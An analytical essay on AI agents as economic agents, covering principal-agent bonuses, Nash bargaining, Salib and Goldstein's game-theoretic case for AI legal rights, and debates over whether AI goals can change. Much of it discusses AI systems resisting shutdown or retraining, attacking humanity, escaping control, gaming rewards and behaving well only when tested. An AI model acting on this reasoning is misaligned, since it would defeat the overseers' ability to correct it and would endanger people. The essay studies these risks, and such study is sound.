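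A goldmine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works illustrates moral hazard. Hard work raises the chance of a find worth $2,000 instead of $500 from one third to two thirds. Without a bonus, the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the richer find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The example has no participation constraint because the miner has no alternative to the mine, an assumption that suits a machine fairly well.

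The bonus itself suits a machine less well. Rauba and colleagues anticipate the objection that language models may not be rational maximisers and reply that developers train them to optimise objective functions. But a model that scored well on an objective in training need not maximise anything in use. Zhou and Ackerman's models had coherent preferences but did no better work for the outcomes they preferred. Rauba and colleagues also admit that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model is, and suggest treating the model's public release as the signing.

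The supervising model is also only a delegator, and the institute is still the principal. If the supervisor's aims differ from the institute's, making the sub-agents loyal to the supervisor could worsen the problem.

Rauba and colleagues propose two kinds of remedy: restricting the outcomes that agents can bring about, and rewarding agents for costly actions that serve the principal. They argue that custom reward signals in training cannot be the whole solution, because these have not prevented self-preserving behaviour. That may be true, but for a machine that does not respond to pay, changing the rewards in training is the closest equivalent to changing its wage. Restrictions do not depend on how the machine responds to rewards. If the model that collects quotes has no access to the purchasing account, it cannot spend the institute's money by itself, whatever its objective.

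## The equal-autonomy model: two parties, each with its own ends

An institute can keep a machine away from the purchasing account only if it has the authority to do so. Suppose instead that the institute has no authority over the purchasing machine, and that the machine has ends of its own, such as a long computation that it runs whenever it can get the hardware. The institute can still get the machine to buy the centrifuge, but only by offering something the machine prefers to whatever else it could be doing.

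In the earlier example, careful work was worth 74 after the cost of care. To leave hidden action aside for now, assume a court can check whether the machine took care and will enforce a promise to do so. The two parties then have 74 to divide.

### Bargaining over the purchase

Suppose the institute would end up with 20 if its own staff bought the centrifuge, and the machine would get 30 from another customer. Neither will accept less than its outside option. These outside options account for 50 of the 74, and the remaining 24 is the surplus, which exists only if they agree.

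John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. The parties should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If the institute gets $x$, the product is

$$(x-20)(74-x-30),$$

which is largest at $x = 32$. The institute gets 32 and the machine 42, so each gains 12. Splitting the whole 74 equally would give a product of 17 × 7 = 119 instead of 144. Nash derived the rule from a few axioms: the parties waste nothing, parties in identical positions get identical shares, the units of measurement make no difference, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen changes nothing. Need and desert do not come into it.

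The institute pays 48 to the machine, which spends 6 of it on care. The principal in the earlier example paid only 6 for the same visible care and kept 74. Most of the difference comes from the machine's new alternative. If the institute could still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would have to pay 36, enough to leave the machine with 30 after care. The remaining 12 is due to the machine's say in setting the price.

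Now suppose the institute can cut the machine's outside option to 0, perhaps by persuading the machine's hosting company to block other customers. The surplus rises to 54, and splitting it equally leaves the institute with 47 and the machine with 27. The institute is 15 better off, although they still produce only 74 together.

The figures are invented, but under this rule each unit that one side takes off the other's outside option moves half a unit of the final split to the side that took it. Gaining the power to lower the machine's outside option would therefore be worth up to 15 to the institute, and preventing that would be worth up to 15 to the machine. Together they could waste up to 30 on this contest, more than the 24 they stood to gain by agreeing.

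The equal-autonomy model no longer applies if the institute can delete a machine that turns down its offer, because the machine could not really have refused.

### The conflict game

Nash's rule assumes that agreements are binding. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) starts from a situation in which they are not. The players are humanity and a future AI system with roughly human-level abilities across most work, goals that conflict with human goals, and the ability to anticipate what others will do. The AI is also "moderately powerful", meaning it has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out fight. The model applies whether or not the AI is conscious.

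Under current law, an AI system with its own goals is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein argue that if the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system cannot achieve its goals if the developer shuts it down or retrains it, so it has reason to resist, and the authorities will side with the developer.

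Each player can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the system down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. An attack by the system is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. With humanity's payoff first, the game is:

| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

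If the system ignores humans, they get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the system attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same holds for the system. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both sides would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains the resources that the loser would have used, fighting destroys value, attacking is better than being caught undefended, and two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein say the exact numbers do not matter as long as their order stays the same. This is true of the table, but some of what they build on it depends on more than the order.

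Threatening to punish the AI system for attacking would not deter it. It already expects people to destroy it if they can, so a fine or some equivalent of a prison sentence would add nothing to what it stands to lose.

### A right not to be deleted

An obvious alternative is to promise the system that nobody will delete it. Humans could still make it work almost entirely for them, and could starve it of computing power, but they would pay a legal penalty for the worst treatment. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing the human attack with "exploit" and giving the system a choice between attacking and obeying:

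| | AI system attacks | AI system obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The right in effect moves 1,500 from humans to the system in the top right cell, changing the payoffs there from 5,000 and 0 to 3,500 and 1,500. An exploited system now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient system and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. This equilibrium avoids war, but it is uncomfortable because the system would do better to attack if humans became kinder and left it alone.

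It is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind can now produce the peaceful result. Humans have to transfer more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the system alone, and it will then attack. They have only 3,999 to divide. For such a right to work, a one-sided attack must be worth more than the sum of the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual attack, which here is 4,000.

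The failure is only partial. Suppose humans transfer 1,500 anyway, so that exploiting an obedient system brings them 2,499. No pair of fixed choices is then stable, but there is an equilibrium in which each side randomises, with humans exploiting about two-thirds of the time and the system attacking about one-third of the time. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe is still unsafe, but an attack was certain in the original game.

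Salib and Goldstein's second and more important objection is that the promise is hard to believe. Humans lose a unit for every unit of protection the system gains, so they always have a reason to take that protection back. If the system expects them to do so eventually, it will attack first, and humans will attack too because they expect this.

### Contract, property and tort

They propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue for wrongful harm (tort), all of which companies already have. These rights support one another. A contract is worth little to a party that cannot keep what it earns, and if people may destroy a machine at will, any offer they make to it is close to a threat.

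Contracts can make trade possible, as a simple sale shows. Without enforcement, a buyer and a seller who both perform get 3 each. One who cheats a performing partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0, and if neither performs, they get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they do not trade. If a court makes a party who cheats a performing partner pay damages and costs, each ends up with 2. Performing is now better for each party whatever the other does, so they trade.

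Humans and the AI system cannot simply sign a contract not to attack each other. If one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to sue. What courts can enforce is ordinary business, such as some computing power in exchange for a vaccine. One such bargain is tiny beside a prize of 5,000. But an attack happens only once, and the parties can trade again and again, at 3 a time. After 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001, and the game looks like this:

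| | AI system attacks | AI system trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Neither side gains any longer by attacking a partner who is willing to trade. Peaceful trade is now an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it to any other outcome. Trade can achieve this, while the right not to be deleted could not, because trade creates value instead of moving it from one side to the other.

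Salib and Goldstein cite research on trade as evidence that it discourages violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. An older review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This is reasonable support for the general idea, but the trial measured votes rather than violence, and neither side in any of these cases expected the other's work to become worthless.

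### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out discounting, the lower weight a party gives to later gains because it is impatient or because the trade might stop. Salib and Goldstein remark in a footnote that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That holds only if the discount is small. If each round counts for $\delta$ times as much as the one before, trade that goes on for ever is worth

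$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. How demanding this is depends on how often the parties trade. With one round a month, they can discount the future by only about 0.7% a year. With one round a day they can discount it by about 20%, which is much easier to believe. The article envisages billions of agreements, so this is a condition on the argument and probably not a refutation of it.

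The treatment of past earnings is more of a problem. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however long it traded beforehand, so a party that attacks after 1,700 rounds gives up the 5,100 it has already earned. It is hard to see why it would lose those gains, since a vaccine it had bought, for example, would still work after the attack. If attackers keep what they have earned, only future trade can deter them, and they must always expect at least another 1,667 rounds.

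The main argument can still hold despite this, because it assumes that nobody knows when the last round will be, but the three-round model in the appendix fails. In that model, each side gets 4 a round from trade, or 12 in all, and a successful attack yields 10. After two rounds of trade, each side has 8. If an attacker could keep the 8, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18, so it would attack. Both sides would expect this, so they would attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first.

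Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium in the long game. A party that expects an attack does better to attack, at 1,000 instead of 0. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Suppose peaceful trade is worth $V$ to each side. Then trading beats attacking only if a party puts the chance that the other will attack below

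$$\frac{V-5000}{V-4000}.$$

The highest risk of attack at which a player does better to trade is about one in a thousand when trade is worth 5,001. It reaches one half when trade is worth 6,000, after 2,000 rounds, and 83% when trade is worth 10,000. So 1,667 rounds make peace possible, but only a very trusting player would rely on it at that point. In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, roughly the safer choice when a player is unsure what the other will do. By this calculation, attacking and trading tie, since a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 6 from each.

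They argue that law can reduce the danger of mutual attack by showing each side what the other intends. They recommend granting rights by the time a system becomes moderately powerful, and preferably well before. Humans could take everything a weak system produces, so sharing the proceeds with it means giving up something they could have kept, which makes their peaceful intentions easier to believe. One objection is that such rights would be difficult to withdraw. They think people would do so quickly enough after a serious attack.

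### What people could still sell

Trade lasts only while each side has something the other wants. People own land, energy and computers that an AI system might value more than they do, but that trade ends once the system has bought them. To keep trading in the long run, people would have to sell their labour, but Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to be more efficient than people at every task that matters to the systems.

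Even then, there may be work for people because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

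An AI system can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time as Alice does, but it may run short of chips. Suppose its goal is to find prime numbers, and any computing power it spends on steering repair robots is unavailable for that search. It would do better to pay a technician to look after the servers, since she does not need advanced chips to live. This argument does not depend on how capable the system is, and if anything, a system that is better at finding primes loses more by doing its own repairs.

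The argument fails if the system is short of energy, because people need energy too. The technician may use more of it than a robot would, in which case the system does better to seize the power supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would have good reason to let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable system would find ways to produce more energy, so that chips would again be the bottleneck.

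Even if chips are the scarce resource, comparative advantage gives the system a reason to want the technician at work, but not a reason to pay her. An attack in this game can permanently disempower the other side without killing anyone, so a victor could keep the loser working. If forced labour is worth 1 a round to the victor, trade overtakes conquest only after 2,500 rounds, because $3n$ must exceed $5000 + n$, and if it is worth 3 a round, trade never overtakes conquest.

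This applies to both sides, and at present more obviously to humans. A developer that can keep an AI system under control already gets the system's work without paying it. Humans have a reason to prefer trade on these terms only if they are likely to lose control of the system, or if the system works much better when it shares in the proceeds.

### The rights they withhold

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power and claim that rights help only at the middle one. Humans can control a low-power system without giving it rights. A high-power system could defeat humanity with almost no losses and needs nothing from people, so it has no reason to keep a bargain. Salib and Goldstein intend the middle level to be very wide, from somewhat below human ability to far above it.

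The article also opposes three rights that most people would consider basic for humans. A right to self-improvement might let a system change the balance of power suddenly. A right to reproduce would let it make unlimited copies of itself, which could coordinate. A right to privacy would let it conceal new abilities, and people are more likely to end up fighting an opponent whose strength they cannot judge. The article makes no strong prediction about the right to vote.

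An AI system with rights would also have duties. Regulators could require it to log what it uses its computing power for and to hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The law could forbid it from buying weapons or political influence. A breach might do no harm until much later, so penalties would depend on how far it had helped the system towards uncontrollable power. Penalties would work because a system with rights would have something to lose, though treating AI systems as defendants raises other difficulties.

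Under this proposal, the purchasing machine and the institute are equals when the machine sells its services. The machine can ask for 48, turn down 40, and sue if the institute doesn't pay. But humans wrote the law under which it sues, can inspect its workings, and decide whether it may improve or copy itself, all without its consent. Because the definition used here rules out authority without consent, the two sides have equal autonomy only in the market.

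### Many players, unequal payoffs

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player, although it has never made decisions as a single agent, because models of war treat states the same way. They also point out that many copies of an AI system with identical goals might act as one. But in their own account of shutdown, a company that replaces a misaligned system keeps the benefit while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation, so the company could attack even if humanity as a whole would lose by it. AI systems with different goals might not all choose peace either. If there were a hundred, each with an independent 1% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one would attack is about 63%.

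*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay posted on an online forum, makes the same complaint about a unified humanity. It also objects that the first such AI system will not face humans as a stranger, because by then it will probably be running part of their economy. The draft gives new payoffs for two degrees of dependence. In the first, the system manages things like supply chains and the electricity grid, but people still control the power plants and data centres:

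| Moderate integration | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 500, 500 | 3,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 4,000 | 3,500, 3,500 |

Humans now get 3,500 from leaving a peaceful system alone and only 3,000 from attacking it. The system still does better by attacking, so humans must attack as well, and mutual attack remains the only equilibrium. In the original game neither side could be trusted, but here the problem comes only from the system's incentive to attack. A human promise of restraint would be sincere, but it wouldn't stop the system from attacking.

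In the second case the system depends on human labour to maintain and expand its data centres:

| Deep integration | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 500, 500 | 2,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 |

Now neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, so peace is an equilibrium, though mutual attack is one too. The system should hold back unless it thinks humans are more than two-thirds likely to attack, and humans should hold back unless they think the system is more than 80% likely to attack.

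The three sets of payoffs can be compared by how much peace must produce in total for neither side to gain by breaking it. In the original game each side needs 5,000, or 10,000 together, but mutual restraint produces only 6,000, so trade has to supply the missing 4,000. Under moderate integration the two sides need 3,000 and 4,000, and peace produces exactly 7,000, so even a small gain from trade would make peace the better choice. Under deep integration they need 5,000 together, and peace produces 8,000. Private rights are one way to make peace worthwhile, and economic dependence that develops without any change in the law is another. All these numbers are made up, and nobody knows which table is closest to the truth.

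The starting point may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it could be a stag hunt, or a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides and each tries to make the other back down. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely applicable and the hardest to escape. That choice is sensible for testing a remedy, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that conflict will happen by default, since the prediction follows almost directly from the choice of game.

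### Whether the machine can believe the promise

Humans make the law, so they could repeal these rights or tax an AI system until the rights were worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and non-citizens cannot vote in most elections either, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them.

That works well against outright confiscation but less well against gradual erosion. A foreign company has a government behind it and can usually leave, but a machine running on someone else's computers may have neither advantage. If a tax cuts the machine's gain from 3 a round to 1, trade takes just over 5,000 rounds to beat an attack instead of 1,667. The legislature may not notice that it has made peace less secure, because its own share has gone up.

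Promises are even harder to believe when power is shifting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the resources to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40%. That 40% is again each side's outside option, and Nash's rule would split the resources equally.

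Now suppose that the AI system will soon be strong enough to win nine wars in ten. War would then be worth 72% to the system and 8% to humans, and the same rule would give the system 82% and humans 18%. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack now, when they can expect 40% from fighting. The system might promise to accept half, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

The article calls this a Thucydides trap, after the historian's view that Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens. It argues that rights which create value avoid the trap, but they do so only if they create enough. In this example, the economy must grow by a factor of more than 2.2 for 18% of it to be worth more than 40% of the present one. Trade with highly capable machines might well produce that growth, but humans would have to be confident of it before they gave up the chance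 to strike first.

### When wealth becomes power

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger, since a machine that can own property can grow rich and may use its wealth to buy the means of winning a war. For this to happen, the system would have to start out moderately powerful, be able to turn its earnings into greater abilities, and become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. They think this is less likely than the good outcomes. They also argue that conflict is practically assured without rights, so at worst rights delay it.

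This depends heavily on the first table. If the chance of conflict without rights is well below 100%, delay is not the worst outcome. Suppose the chance is 20% and humans would lose half of such conflicts, so their overall chance of losing is 10%. If rights halve the chance of conflict but give the machine time to become unbeatable, the chance of losing is still 10%. In this example, rights would make humans safer only if they cut the chance of conflict by more than half.

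They suggest the duties described above and better human defences as remedies. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. So would a mechanism that crippled the production of advanced chips if an AI system seized control, since people can manage without such chips more easily than it can. These measures might keep the peace by giving humans more power over the machine's outside option, but that power would also let humans demand better terms.

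### Smaller deals

A company could offer a machine a bargain without any change in the law. For example, it could promise the machine some computing time to use for its own purposes if it completes a difficult project or discloses that its goals differ from the company's. But under present law the company could break that promise without penalty and, as the machine's owner, take back anything it had given.

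The machine would have to rely on trust, but perhaps not much. In the sale described earlier, a seller that delivers first gets 3 if the buyer pays and 0 if not, while one that refuses to deal gets 1, so delivering is worthwhile if the chance of payment is better than one in three. The company could improve the odds by paying part of the price in advance, or by making its promise to a person or charity that can sue and would spend the money as the machine asked.

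Such deals require the smallest offers while the machine is weak. Suppose it expects its developer to replace it soon, and an attack would have a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 5,000 and would otherwise gain it nothing. Attacking is then worth 250 to the machine, so a promise of 300 for peaceful disclosure is better if the machine believes it. If it thinks the developer has only a 50% chance of keeping the promise, the offer has to exceed 500. If the attack's chance of success rises to 50% and the machine trusts the developer no more than before, the offer has to exceed the full 5,000 prize.

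Bargaining with a machine works only if its behaviour responds to what people offer it. Salib and Goldstein assume that it does, which is reasonable for a system that makes long-term plans to pursue its own goals. The language models Zhou and Ackerman tested showed no such response. A developer that wants to bargain with a model like these should first test, with small stakes, whether it keeps its side of a deal when doing so is to its disadvantage.

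## Where a machine's interests can diverge from a person's

A test of that kind can show that a machine breaks its deals, but not why. The institute has the same difficulty if its purchasing machine buys the wrong centrifuge. There are at least five possible causes, and each has a different remedy:

| Source of divergence | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| A badly stated objective | Rewriting the objective |
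| Missing information about what the person wants | Telling the machine, or getting it to ask |
| A developer's or platform's interests built into the machine | Changing what the company builds in, or changing company |
| Ends acquired in training | Retraining the machine |
| Ends the machine adopts by its own reasoning | Persuading the machine, or offering it something |

Divergence caused by a faulty objective, missing information or a platform's influence fits the principal–agent model, because people can correct it without the machine's agreement. A machine that has adopted a goal through its own reasoning fits the equal-autonomy model, provided that nobody has the authority to overrule it. Goals acquired in training are harder to classify, because retraining could be either repairing a fault or interfering with goals that belong to the machine.

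### Badly stated objectives

Suppose a machine buying a centrifuge earns a point for each condition it meets: a price of no more than $40,000, a service contract, and delivery this quarter. It chooses one that costs $39,000, arrives this quarter, and has a one-week service contract. The machine earns all three points, although the staff obviously wanted cover for several years.

*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) discusses what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the King Midas problem, the difficulty of stating an objective precisely enough to avoid harmful side effects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples from real systems. One agent's reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Engineers wanted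 another system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick. It learned to turn the red brick upright and let go.

Both systems pursued exactly the objective they were given, but people had asked for something different from what they wanted. This gap arises for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

### Missing information

A machine can also have the right objective, to buy whatever the staff want, without knowing what they want. Russell recommends building machines that pursue people's objectives but remain uncertain what those are, because the uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

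Suppose the laboratory needs either a large floor-standing centrifuge or a small benchtop one. The right choice is worth 80, the wrong one is worth 20, and asking the staff takes time worth 3. If the machine assigns a 70% probability to the staff wanting the large one, ordering it without asking is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. Asking first is worth 80 − 3 = 77, so the machine asks. More generally, if its best guess has probability $p$ of being right, ordering without asking is worth $20 + 60p$, so asking is better when $p$ is below 95%.

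This works only if the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. A machine that is 99% sure but right only 70% of the time will order without asking, at an average loss of 15 to the institute. Wright and Sparks agree with Russell that uncertainty is essential, but complain that his account is unclear about what kind the machine needs.

### The interests of developers and platforms

The company that built the institute's purchasing machine may earn money from what the machine buys. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests shape a user's machine. A machine that favours them while supposedly working for the user is a "double agent".

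Suppose one centrifuge is worth $9,000 more to the institute than it costs. Another is worth only $7,000 more, but its seller pays the platform a $4,000 commission. If the machine counts each dollar of commission as equal to 60 cents of value to the institute, it scores the second centrifuge at $9,400 and buys it. The institute is $2,000 worse off than if the machine had bought the first, and the platform gains $4,000.

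The institute may never notice the loss, since it still comes out $7,000 ahead. At this weight and commission, the machine will never lose the institute more than $2,400 on a single purchase, so no order will look outrageous. But over fifty purchases, the loss could reach $120,000.

Search engines and social media already have conflicts of interest with their users. Stocker and Lehr think AI agents could make these conflicts worse, because people will rely on agents more heavily and may believe that they alone control their agents. Advertisers now pay websites for human attention. If machines do the browsing, advertisers may instead pay AI developers to influence what the machines choose. Users with skills, data and money can build or adapt their own machines, but most people can do little more than word their requests carefully. Stocker and Lehr also point out that the better an agent serves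 its user, the more the user trusts it, and the more damage it can do if it stops serving them well.

Their essay does not measure how often any of this happens, and they argue that regulators first need ways to measure it. A developer's influence can also be good for the public, for example when it prevents the machine from buying equipment that the institute may not legally own. None of these cases requires the machine to have goals of its own. The conflict is between the institute and a company, so the usual remedies for conflicts of interest apply, such as disclosing or banning commissions.

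### Ends acquired in training

A machine can learn the wrong goal even if its reward in training was correct. Suppose the developer trained the purchasing machine on thousands of simulated purchases, and every good one ended with a signed order. The machine might have learned to get good equipment for its users or to get orders signed. Nobody can tell which until the institute asks for a centrifuge when none on the market fits the laboratory. The right decision is to buy nothing, but a machine that learned to get orders signed will order one anyway.

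A machine can learn a goal in training that differs from the one its designers intended, then pursue it in new settings. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to treat collecting keys as a goal too. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could in places with plenty of them. When researchers moved it to new surroundings, it cut down the forest.

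Thorstad doubts that this will lead to disaster, because the known examples mostly involve very simple systems and such mistakes should become rarer as developers train systems in a wider range of situations. He also distinguishes slight misalignment from catastrophic misalignment. A system that valued drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it would not threaten anybody. This is a reasonable reply to predictions of catastrophe, but lesser mistakes still matter to the institute, which has spent $39,000 on a centrifuge it cannot use.

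Which model fits depends on what makes an end the machine's own. One can argue that the urge to get orders signed belongs to the machine because no person chose it. One can also argue that the urge is a manufacturing defect, which the machine did not choose either. On that view, the machine has no autonomy over ends, and its interests diverge from the person's in the ordinary way the principal–agent model describes.

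The second argument is stronger when people can retrain the machine without its agreement, and weaker if the machine acts to protect its goal, for example by placing sensible orders whenever the developer tests it. Thorstad mentions this possibility as one of two reasons why bad goals may be hard to detect. The other is that engineers still struggle to interpret what goes on inside complex systems.

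### The case for a fixed final goal

Suppose the machine reads the institute's publications, concludes that the planned experiments cannot work, and decides that the $40,000 should buy a freezer for a vaccine clinic. Nobody gave the machine this goal, and no part of its training rewarded it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational machine could adopt such a goal.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, sets out the case against, which he calls the finality argument and goes on to reject:

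1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal, one that it does not pursue for the sake of anything else, and judges every action by it.
2. Changing the goal is an action, so the agent judges the change by the goal it has now.
3. An agent that changes its goal becomes less likely to achieve the present one.
4. A rational agent will therefore never change its final goal.

A machine whose final goal was to equip the institute would never switch to vaccines, because the institute would then have no centrifuge.

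Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but that other reasons can outweigh this one. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, similarly describes the drives of advanced AI systems as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

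Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goals. Other parties who can see its goals may trust it more if it changes them. Other parties may have preferences about its goals. The agent may already have a goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, part of its goal may matter so rarely that it isn't worth the resources needed to store it.

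Trust could provide such a reason in the earlier game of the brief and the market search, where the machine gets only 2 because it cannot make a binding promise. If it could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let the institute verify this, the institute would write the detailed brief and the machine would get 3. Adding this goal would therefore serve the machine's existing goals.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that must repeatedly press one of two buttons and initially wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left makes it want only to press right, and pressing right makes it want only to press left. To keep its present goal, the agent would have to press right every time, so it would never get what it wants. If it lets its goal change, it will alternate between the buttons and press left five times in ten.

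Such cases are unusual, and Gallow finds some support for Bostrom's view. Even if an agent's desires are drawn at random, instrumental rationality (skill in choosing means to ends) makes it somewhat more likely to choose options that preserve those desires. But the bias may be weak, since with three options it means only that the agent picks the favored one more than a third of the time. Gallow also proves that in a single decision with $n$ options, an agent with random desires has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given option, or 25% with three options, provided it can care about every difference between their outcomes.

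A more serious objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow adds that being a billionaire would be useful, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail.

The same applies to protecting a goal. Suppose the purchasing machine's present goal is worth 10 to it if the institute leaves the goal alone and 4 if the institute rewrites it. The machine would gain 6 by obstructing the change. If it also puts a value of 7 on not obstructing the institute, it will accept the change. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect that a machine would gain by protecting its goal, but does not rule out that it places a higher value on not obstructing the institute.

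Some people reply that a very capable machine could obstruct changes with almost no downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the machine's desires that nobody is supposed to have. Omohundro's qualification also applies, since a designer could counteract the drive by making the machine value accepting correction. The objection shows that machines need not protect their goals, but it does not show that developers know how to make them value correction.

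### The case for revisable goals

Totschnig wants to show only that a machine could come to set its own final goal, not that anyone could build such a machine today. He begins with people, who sometimes give up a political cause for their families, or the reverse. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such people never had a truly final goal, because evolution left them with a muddle of instincts and social influences. Engineers, they say, can program a machine properly.

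That reply is less convincing for language models, which developers train on human writing rather than program with one explicit goal. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that AI systems have goals and optimise them in the way these arguments assume. If a machine's goals are as muddled as a person's, it has no well-defined final goal, so the finality argument does not apply to it.

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, partly because the agent has to interpret what those goals mean. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into them. But the machine would have to decide whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. A technical specification would not settle every such question,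 because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If an eighteenth-century chemist had left a standing order for apparatus to collect phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, a modern buyer would have to give up or guess what the chemist would have wanted with better information.

Totschnig counts such reinterpretation as full autonomy "for all practical purposes", because nobody can predict where it will lead. That seems to confuse being unpredictable with choosing one's own ends. A new buyer who learns that this laboratory uses "centrifuge" to mean a much faster type may order something that surprises the finance office, but she was only missing information and is still trying to carry out her instructions.

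Totschnig's argument about validity bears more directly on self-chosen ends. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its force only from some value the goal serves, so it would adopt a goal only if it recognised such a value. Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal as a result, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

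On this view, the purchasing machine would want to know why the institute should have a centrifuge, and might find no good answer. But it might keep pursuing its goal even if it understood that the goal had no justification. Bostrom's earlier paper can be used to support this objection. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that a strong standing desire could override whatever the agent believed. He cites Derek Parfit's imaginary man who plans his life sensibly except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning, and a machine could have a similar defect.

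The dispute is over whether recognising that a goal is pointless is enough to make an agent drop it. Totschnig assumes that it is, at least for a general intelligence, but people keep up habits they think are worthless, which suggests otherwise. Bostrom's objection shows only that a machine could go on pursuing a pointless goal, so some machines might still revise their goals.

Totschnig concludes that people need not fear a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but cannot hope for a powerful machine that stays under their control. The first conclusion is too optimistic, because a machine could do great damage before it reconsidered its goal, and the new goal might be worse.

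### Whether true autonomy makes a machine ethical

If machines can choose their ends, it matters whether anything limits the choice. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that ethics is built into autonomy itself. Their argument, which descends from Immanuel Kant, runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it. A hiccup has causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason.
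2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot be unethical.

The claim that coherence requires ethics rests on the idea that if a reason justifies an action for one agent, it justifies that action for every agent in the same position. Suppose the purchasing machine falsely tells a supplier that it has a lower quote in order to get a discount. This reason for lying defeats itself if every buyer who has it acts on it, because suppliers would then ignore such claims and the lie would not work.

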